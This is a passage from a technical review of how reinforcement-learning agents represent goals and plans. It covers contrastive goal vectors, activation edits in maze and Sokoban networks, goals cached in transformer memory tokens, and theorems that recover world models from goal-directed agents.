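The explanation from Bastankhah and colleagues starts from the similarity ψ(s) · ψ(g) between the vector of a visited state and the vector of the goal. They assume that training aligns each pair's vector with the average vector of the states that follow it:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(f)]

Substituting this into the score, and writing out the random gap between s and f, gives

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)]

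where sₜ is the state t steps later. This is their first theorem. An agent that maximises its score for the goal also maximises a discounted sum of similarities along its path. In effect, every state carries a reward equal to its resemblance to the goal, although nobody programmed one.

Such a reward can lead the agent away from a nearby goal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one action leads straight into a region whose similarity to the goal is 0.8, where the agent can stay. Another action leads through three states with a similarity of 0 and then to the goal, whose similarity to itself is 1. Counting from the next state, the first route has a value of 0.8 and the second has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent takes the first, even if the region has nothing to do with the goal.

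The alignment assumption is strong because an average of different unit vectors is always shorter than 1, so φ(s, a) can equal it exactly only if all the states that may follow the pair have the same vector. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that training produces this result when the recorded trajectories have no states in common, which is rarely true of an agent that starts each episode in the same place. They also consider vectors spread evenly over all directions, for which the average points the same way as φ(s, a) but is much shorter, about 1/64 as long for vectors of 64 numbers. This weaker alignment is enough to identify the same best action, because it multiplies every total by the same positive factor.

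### How failed routes lose their resemblance

If similarity never changed, the agent would stay in the first region it found that resembled the goal. The second theorem describes how training prevents this. Before training, the network gives nearly the same vector to every state, so every state looks similar to the goal. The theorem models this by giving all the vectors an equal component along ψ(g), plus random noise. It also assumes that ψ(g) stays fixed, the goal is absent from the data, the vectors and batches are large, and each update is small. Under these conditions, training drives the similarity between the visited states and the goal to zero.

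Training removes a component shared by all the vectors because it adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't help match states with their pasts. Each update adds to φ(s, a) a small multiple of the difference between its positive example and a weighted average of the future states' vectors. The shared component cancels in this difference, so the update lengthens only the rest of the vector. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks all of it, including the shared component. For example, suppose a vector has a shared component of 0.8 towards the goal and 0.6 in other directions. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the length becomes 1.06, and rescaling reduces the goal component to 0.75. Repeated updates bring the goal component to zero.

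States that the agent has not visited keep their high similarity to the goal, so the agent heads for them next. When it reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states along the way, which should raise their similarity. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this last step in experiments but did not prove it.

To test whether the process needs a neural network, the researchers stored a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state and updated these vectors directly. The agent knows where each action leads and favours actions whose next state has a vector close to the goal's. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the most visited states became the least similar to the goal before the first success and the most similar afterwards. Because this agent looks only one step ahead, it explores without planning a route.

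They then replaced the vectors with a table of similarities, one for each pair of state and goal. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and still had a low success rate at the end. This is probably because the loss doesn't change the table entries for a goal until that goal appears in the data, so the agent cannot rule out the places it has searched. By contrast, a state's vector changes whenever the program compares that state with others, which also changes its similarity to the goal.

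An agent can explore even without a real goal. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent a random goal vector that didn't represent any state. The rooms became less similar to this vector roughly in the order the agent visited them, and the agent eventually covered the whole maze. In a similar run that continued until similarity was zero everywhere, the agent eventually moved at random. When they drew a new random goal vector for each episode, similarity fell unevenly, and the agent often got trapped in small areas where similarity remained slightly higher.

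Liu and colleagues had seen less success when they gave their agent an impossible position in a maze as its goal. The agent seemed to head for that position, got stuck, and left a fair part of the maze unexplored. This agent used neural networks, in which an update for visited states can also move the goal's vector. The theorem holds that vector fixed, which may explain the difference.

### Editing the vectors

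The theorems predict that the agent should seek states that resemble its goal even when the resemblance is misleading. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a continuous version of the four-room maze.

First, they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points during training. The agent went to the nearest region with high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. An agent that accurately estimated its chance of reaching the goal would have gone straight there. But this test changed only the agent's starting position, so some other property of those regions could have attracted it.

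In the next two tests, the researchers changed the vectors themselves. When they gave a patch of the top-right room the same vector as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often than in an unedited run. It often made a detour through the patch even when it reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room during and after training and found other routes to the goal.

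Together these edits are good evidence that resemblance to the goal vector causes the agent's movements. The maze layout and goal location stayed the same, and edits with opposite signs had opposite effects. If the agent were attracted to any unusual vector, the negative one should have attracted it too.

In the continuous maze, a separate policy network chooses the actions and learns from the scores, so editing the vectors probably works by changing what this network learns. Activation patching, by contrast, alters a single run of a finished network. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the goal vector shapes the policy during training than of how the finished policy processes its goal input. Tracing that processing would require editing the policy network's own activations.

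In another experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues changed the goal instead of the states. Using the version without neural networks, they added the vectors of two goals and scaled the sum to length 1. The agent reached the two goals about equally often, and in many episodes it visited both. When they gave it only the right-hand goal, its path did not pass through the other. A vector halfway between two goals can therefore produce behaviour directed at both, which is hard to explain if the vector only selects one of several stored routines.

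A general attraction to new states does not by itself explain the contrastive agent's behaviour. The researchers compared it with an agent that receives a bonus for novelty. In an ordinary four-room maze, the contrastive agent covered 90 percent of the grid cells and the novelty-seeking agent 82 percent. They then added a coordinate that changed at random whenever the agent was in one particular room, so that room always had new states to visit. The contrastive agent now covered only 36 percent of the enlarged space, compared with 91 percent for the novelty-seeking agent. The contrastive agent's success rate fell by only about 8 points from 98 percent.

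Contrastive vectors can also drive exploration without any goal. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent directly for actions whose future states its vectors predict poorly. As with the single-goal agent, the agent performed worse when they replaced the two vectors with one combined network.

The evidence for resemblance is weaker outside mazes. On a robot arm, Bastankhah and colleagues observed the hand moving towards regions of high similarity, which then lost that similarity, but they did not edit the vectors. Their networks also had only two hidden layers. Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that networks of up to 1,024 layers improved contrastive agents' performance by a factor of 2 to 50 and produced qualitatively different behaviour. Resemblance may therefore not explain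 everything contrastive agents do.

### Waypoints between two vectors

The single-goal agent scores actions without computing which states lie between its current state and the goal, but contrastive vectors can contain that information. *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under two assumptions, a simple formula gives the vectors of likely intermediate states, or waypoints.

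They train an encoder ψ and a matrix A, so that Aψ(x) predicts the vectors of the states that follow x. The score is minus half the squared distance between this prediction and the vector of a later state. The first assumption is that the vectors of all states together have a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same variance c in every direction. The second is that training reaches its optimum, so that the scores give exact probability ratios. Given a start vector ψ₀ and a goal vector ψ_g, the vector of a waypoint then also has a Gaussian distribution, with mean

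μ = Σ(Aψ₀ + Aᵀψ_g), where Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c + 1)) AᵀA + ((c + 1)/c) I

If A is the identity matrix I and c is very large, the mean is the midpoint between start and goal, and several waypoints are evenly spaced along the line between them. For a start at (0, 4) and a goal at (8, 0), three waypoints are at (2, 3), (4, 2) and (6, 1). A smaller c moves the waypoints towards zero. With c = 1, a single waypoint is at (3.2, 1.6) instead of (4, 2).

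The path is straight only in the vector space. Because the encoder is nonlinear, the corresponding states can follow a winding route around walls. A program can recover a state from an inferred vector by looking up the recorded state with the nearest vector. *MoMo* (2026), a later method based on the same result, also does this.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the waypoints in a maze with a simple controller that could reach nearby targets but failed at distant ones. Following the waypoints raised the controller's success rate on the hardest goals from 18 to 84 percent. Interpolating between vectors from VIP, another method that learns how far apart states are in time, did not help, so vectors can contain information about distance without having the geometry that interpolation needs. The proof does not show how inaccurate the waypoints become when its assumptions hold only approximately.

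They call inferring intermediate states "planning", whether or not an agent acts on them. The stricter definition used so far also requires those states to determine the present action. In the maze test, the encoder only makes a plan possible. A separate program computes the waypoints and the controller acts on them, so the system as a whole plans. The agent studied by Bastankhah and colleagues also has contrastive vectors, but no step that turns them into a route. The interpolation theorem does not directly cover this agent's vectors, since they all have length 1 and φ(s, a) is not a linear function of ψ(s).

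Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, built the missing step into an agent called C-Slerp. Its vectors have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, and the agent places waypoints along an arc instead of a straight line. If the start and goal vectors are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints are at 30 and 60 degrees. The agent also applies a learned rotation, since travelling from one state to another may be harder than returning.

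At regular intervals, C-Slerp estimates how many waypoints the rest of the journey needs and computes their vectors. It then gives the policy the furthest waypoint that the policy seems able to reach, in place of the final goal. C-Slerp therefore plans in the same minimal sense as the earlier agents that predict subgoals. It computes its route with a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives or checking for obstacles, and relies on the learned vectors to reflect any obstacles.

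C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. When Park and colleagues removed the waypoints and gave the policy the final goal directly, it made little progress on the eight-cube tower, which shows that contrastive vectors alone are not enough for the task. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints also made little progress. The agent succeeded only when it could change the number of waypoints as the tower grew.

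## Goal locations and plans in networks that solve mazes and Sokoban

The agents in this section observe their goal as part of the scene, either as a piece of cheese in a maze or as marked squares onto which they have to push boxes. They receive no separate target, so the results don't show directly how a decision transformer uses its return token.

Studies of these networks still set a standard of evidence for planning. C-Slerp plans with a waypoint formula that its designers supplied, but the maze and Sokoban networks have no such component, so any plan must have developed in training. Many of their activations also correspond to particular squares of the board, so a researcher can find where a network represents a goal or a future move, change that representation, and see where the agent goes. In Sokoban, researchers have run the test described in the first section, editing the represented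 route while keeping the goal and the walls the same.

### A maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in random mazes. It has 15 convolutional layers. Each layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image and produces several grids of activations, called channels.

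In training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance, which would not be expected if the agent chose by length of route.

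About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

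Changing one of 32,768 activations could redirect the agent. When Mini and colleagues set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

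These figures are for a single step. At 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3 percent of the time. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, where the agent tended to go anyway.

Other edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

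The experiments show that the network represents a goal location and uses it to choose actions, but they don't show how it turns that location into a route. Mini and colleagues did not look for a representation of the squares between the agent and the goal. Later work has used the task mainly to study misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task in a version that can combine mazes where the cheese is in a corner with mazes where it is in a random place.

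A recurrent network can learn to compute the route itself. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes one that does this in mazes without loops. The network marks each dead end as negative and extends the mark to the next junction. If all the branches that reach a junction are negative, it marks the junction negative too and continues until only the route remains. The method can connect any two points but do little else. This work, from February 2023, led to FAR.AI's research on Sokoban.

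### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled area of 8 by 8 squares. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable.

Most of the research is on the DRC (deep repeating ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The usual version has three layers, each of which keeps 32 channels of activations for every square and updates them from the square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick. The network also carries its activations over to the next move.

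*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. During these steps, the network saw the first view repeatedly and its moves were not carried out. In levels that it solved only with this extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra time.

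The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. The circling seems to serve mainly to give the network more time. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early ones. When the team replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then spent at least 30 steps making the same moves it had originally made after the circle in 60 percent of levels.

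To see how the network uses this time, the team trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square. The probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. While the agent moved in circles, the route the probe decoded grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other episodes.

The team then edited the activations to change the probe's prediction at a box's square. On difficult levels, the box moved in the new direction 49.3 percent of the time. This average includes directions that would have ruined the level, and the agent tended to resist those. The success rate was 82.5 percent when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. When the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The team found no sign that the network held several plans at once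 and compared their values, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this way.

### Imposing another plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. The definition used so far does not include the second condition.

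They trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Either can also be "never". If the agent is going to push a box three squares to the right, for example, the box direction is "right" at the box's present square and the next two. The predictions for all the squares form a map of the intended routes.

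Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for one square. The probes predicted both properties far better than probes on the raw observation. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares improved the predictions very little, so each part of the plan is stored at the square it concerns.

Decoding the map at each tick showed that routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over later ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided this. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the decoded plans steadily became better predictions of what it later did. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it comes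 mainly from individual examples in handmade levels.

To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to one square that led onto the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar length for comparison:

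| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits specified only one step of the long route, so the network had to produce the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the whole plan shifted to the long route, which is much stronger evidence than a change in the next action alone. However, each level offered only two routes, so an edit could make the agent take the long one merely by discouraging the short one. The random vectors also sometimes made the agent take the long route, and their success rates varied widely between vectors.

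The two studies report different results for editing the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent at least 90 percent of the time, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that a similar probe did so only 7.1 percent of the time on difficult levels. The gap is probably due in part to differences in the levels and the editing method. Another likely reason is a later analysis's finding that the agent's planned path affects its next move only when it isn't pushing a box.

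### The circuit that builds the plan

That analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), showed that the plan can be read without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent future movements. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will move right. Some channels represent moves in the near future and others represent later ones, so the network can store different directions for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

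When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from earlier computation, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing the path channels for boxes and the agent changed the next move as intended 88.1 percent of the time. They argue that the earlier probes had less effect because those probes also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

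The weights between the channels show how the network builds a route. It first activates a short segment of squares next to each box and each target. Other weights then extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. If a box has to make six moves to the right and each segment grows by one square per tick, the forward segment covers moves 1 to 3 while the backward segment covers moves 6 to 4, so they meet after three ticks. At the same rate, a route of twelve moves would take six ticks.

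When two routes conflict, the channels for different directions inhibit one another, and the stronger route suppresses the weaker one. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first, so the network can select them without comparing lengths. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the inhibitory weights between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The earlier study had failed to find this competition between simultaneous plans.

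Walls produce negative activations, which stop a segment of the route from growing. The same weights that extend a route also carry a negative activation back along it, erasing the last few steps until another branch can take over. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. This experiment provides a mechanism for the revisions that Bush and colleagues observed and considerably strengthens the case that the network evaluates its plans.

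Taufeeque and colleagues also used their understanding of the circuit to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including walls, and long routes tended to fade on larger ones. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, using a substitute output stage for larger boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

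The weights contain part of a model of the game, since they encode which square a move leads to and which moves a wall prevents. This evidence is direct, whereas other arguments infer a model from behaviour. The activations also act somewhat like values, because obstacles lower them and the network selects the highest one. But they don't fall as the route gets longer, as they would if they estimated a return from which each step subtracts 0.1.

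Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, a post about the earlier work, uses the same term but adds that "it's not clear that it will behave as a utility maximizer". The circuit supports this narrower reading, because it finds routes from boxes to targets and nothing in it suggests that it could pursue a different kind of goal.

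### How far the Sokoban evidence extends

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) criticises studies that infer planning in language models from successful probes, since a model that always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't need to plan. The Sokoban results answer this objection because researchers have both replaced the networks' plans and disabled parts of the process that builds them.

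*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) objects that such evidence from games is "task-specific and horizon-bound". It is doubtful that the Sokoban evidence is horizon-bound, since the probes that Bush and colleagues used cover every later move in the episode. The criticism that the evidence is task-specific is fair. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because it keeps separate activations for each square and updates them from neighbouring squares.

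The repeated ticks are not essential. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar agents that run through their layers only once per move. Agents that carried their activations from one move to the next performed best with two to four layers. Agents without this memory needed more layers and still did worse. Using the probes from Bush and colleagues, the researchers found that a two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but caught up within a few moves. An agent can therefore continue building its plan while it acts. The researchers did not edit these plans to test whether the plans guide the agent.

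*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a partial check on the original findings. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their results. Chung is an author of both papers. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at finding representations of future moves and worse at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the network's search from both ends.

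### Results cached in memory tokens

A network can also reach new goals without selecting a learned routine or working out a route when it acts. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers to find rewards in unfamiliar environments. The input is a record of exploration, in which each memory token contains the state, action, next state and reward for one step. A final query token gives the agent's current state, and the network outputs an action. The input doesn't specify the goal, so the network has to infer it from where a reward appears in the record. Its weights stay fixed, and each environment uses new vectors to represent states.

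In a 5 by 5 grid, the agent performed almost optimally after a single reward in the record. It took a shorter path than the one it had seen in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for acting at random. These shorter paths often went through states that were not in the record.

Fang and Rajan then looked for signs of two standard methods, following value estimates and planning a route. An agent that follows values needs estimates that rise towards the goal. In the grid, a probe could decode such estimates from the query token, but it was more accurate when the values were based on straight-line distance than on the steps the agent could actually take. In a second environment, a branching maze, the probe could decode values only within two or three steps of the reward. An agent that plans a route when it acts should draw on memories of the states along the way. The query token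 relied mainly on memories of states near the agent and near the goal, and the agent still acted correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked attention to memories of the states in between.

In the grid, the network seems to calculate a direction. Probes could read the agent's coordinates and the angle to the goal by the second layer, and blocking that layer's attention to memories near the agent or the goal made the agent's actions worse. If the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 2), the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent can step right without representing any cell on the way. This strategy works because the grid is open. In the ring from the first section, an agent using it at cell 3 would walk into the wall in front of cell 4.

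The branching maze requires a different strategy. It has 127 states arranged as a tree, and the reward is at the end of a branch. The agent should take a left or right branch only at the six states on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, apart from the goal, it should go back towards the root. An agent that always went back would choose correctly in 120 of the 127 states, but it would end up at the root and never reach a distant reward.

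The network appears to solve this by marking the memories on the path. A probe on the memory tokens could detect whether each memory was on the path, and this information seemed to spread outwards from the reward across the layers. In the last layer, the query token needed only the memories of the agent's current state. When marked, these memories also contained enough information to choose the correct branch. When Fang and Rajan restricted the query token to memories off the path, its choices became worse.

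The record comes before the query, and a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so these marks cannot depend on the agent's current position. The network has therefore worked out which way to turn at each of the six states before it receives that position. Unlike a goal-conditioned value function, which keeps such results in its weights, this network stores them in its activations, for an environment it has only just encountered.

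One could describe the marking as early planning, since it identifies a path to the goal that later determines the action. Fang and Rajan's tests rule out only the retrieval of a full route at the moment of choice. The grid strategy is the clearer exception, because it computes something new about the goal without representing any later state or selecting a stored routine. However, the evidence for the angle and the marks comes only from probes and limits on attention. A stronger test would change the angle or erase a mark and check whether the agent turned accordingly.

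The same kind of caching could occur in a decision transformer. A researcher who looked for a route only at the token that produces the action might find none, even if the network had computed its parts at earlier positions.

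## When reaching many goals implies a model of the environment

The evidence so far comes from looking inside particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue from behaviour instead in *General agents contain world models* (listed in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*). They proved that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out how its environment behaves, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

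*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of every transition probability with a known limit on the error. A transition probability is the chance p that action a in state s leads to state s′.

### The assumptions and the bound

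The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

A basic goal is for a given state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of basic goals, or several such sequences as alternatives. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence, so "reach cell 3 and then cell 6, or else reach cell 4" has depth 2.

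The agent's regret δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to some depth D, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability with

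error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle deeper goals. For a transition that always or never happens, p(1 − p) is zero and the estimate is exact. The bound is much weaker for rare transitions. With D = 21 and no regret, the error for p = 0.01 may be as large as 0.03, three times the probability, so the agent need not have learned much about rare events.

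### A bet on a slippery cell

Suppose that cell 1 of the ring is slippery. A clockwise step from it reaches cell 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A researcher who does not know this number places the agent in cell 5 and gives it a composite goal with two alternatives:

- step clockwise first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- step anticlockwise first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed more than k times.

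The first action commits the agent to one alternative. There is no time limit, so it can always return to cell 1 for another try, but it has no control over how many tries succeed. The better first action therefore depends only on which outcome is likelier:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Anticlockwise |
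| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Clockwise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Clockwise |

The researcher raises k from zero and records only the first action each time. An optimal agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. Richens and colleagues also give a version that subtracts one half from k, which would make the estimate 0.65. Ten tries cannot give a more precise estimate, because any p between about 0.65 and 0.74 produces a switch at 7. Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, and more tries narrow the range.

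An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.2 it still has to switch at 7, because choosing the less likely outcome at k = 6 or k = 7 would reduce its chance of success too much. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. For the ring, this takes 8 × 2 × 8 × 10 = 1,280 bets. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at all goals up to the given depth, but the proof uses only bets of this kind.

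The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. To land in a chosen set of states on the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to get there. The right choice is the same whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or of 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues prove that no transition probability can be bounded from such an agent's choices. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are. The longer goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare an event with its opposite, which shows whether the event's probability is above or below one half.

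### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. To estimate a transition's probability, they used a simpler bet, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true probability of success is 0.7, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, which is less than that of two failures in a row (0.09) but slightly more than that of three (0.027). An agent that picks the more likely run therefore switches from failures to successes when the run of failures reaches three, which gives an estimate of about 0.72.

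The table shows the mean error over all transitions:

| Random steps in training | Goal depth up to 10 | Goal depth up to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly improved the extraction for agents with little training, presumably because those agents were wrong about the environment. At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extraction still worked, and its mean error fell at about the theorem's worst-case rate.

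However, these agents were model-based: each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that queries can recover a model that the researchers built in, but it does not test whether a network without a built-in model would acquire one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, come closer to such a test. They studied agents that learn action values Q(s, a, g) for several goals, and searched for the transition probabilities that make those values consistent with one another:

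Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward, and V is the value of the next state. One goal may not be enough. In the ring without the slippery cell, cells 1 and 7 are both one step from cell 0, so values for goal 0 don't distinguish an action that leads to cell 1 from one that leads to cell 7. Values for goal 3 do, because cell 1 is two steps from cell 3 and cell 7 is four steps from it. When transitions are random, each goal gives only one equation for the unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in general, as many goals as states are sufficient.

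In a four-room maze, researchers recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, four when there was wind, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. With a simulated two-jointed arm, four position goals were enough to recover a useful model. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen velocities, although the original agent had trained only on position goals. This is good evidence that learned values can contain more about an environment than their training goals required. It does not show that the original agent could use the information, since the researchers extracted the model and trained the new policies on it.

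They also report a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its extracted model. They calculate the model from the agent's values, so better values should produce a more accurate model. The correlation therefore does not show that a model caused the performance.

### How much the goals already ask

The theorem assumes more than the ability to reach many goals. In the slippery ring there is only one route between any two cells, so the best action for each of the 56 pairs of cell and goal is the same whether p is 0.7 or 0.1. We therefore can't infer p from a policy that reaches every cell perfectly. We can infer it only from the agent's choices on the bets, and offering those bets is close to asking the agent for the probability directly.

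Cifuentes (2026) makes a related point in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the theorem. After the first action, an agent that moves at random will eventually complete the ten tries, and it has the best possible chance of winning the bet. The goals require the agent to judge which event is likelier, but not to navigate well or even to see where it is. The theorem therefore still holds when all states look alike, as long as the goals refer to the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such an environment need not know any transition probability. Cifuentes also notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

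The same paper shows that agents with stochastic policies can also be queried, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent with a δ of one half could toss a coin on every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with a much more realistic one based on average regret over the bets. It also considers agents that cannot see the full state. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with a clear margin, an agent with low regret must have different memory states for them. A researcher can't tell from simple bets how different the agent's predictions are, because the right choice is the same for an event with a probability of 0.6 as for one of 0.9. To recover the probability, the researcher has to have the agent choose between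 betting on the event and entering lotteries with a range of known probabilities.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent meets a uniform bound on regret. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that uses only the current state and goal violates any such bound once goals are deep enough. This happens because shortfalls compound. If an agent is 90 percent as good as the best policy at a task, it is only 12 percent as good at a goal that repeats the task twenty times. This weakens one attraction of the original theorem, which guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model for any δ below 1 if the depth is large enough.

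Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. At a depth of 100, they bound the error at 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they were at uncertified ones. A serious drawback is that certification checks the agent's choices against the true transition probability, which the researcher must already have. The low error among certified transitions is thus partly a result of selection. Lu and colleagues also prove that where the agent is not competent, a wrong model can explain its behaviour just as well as the correct one.

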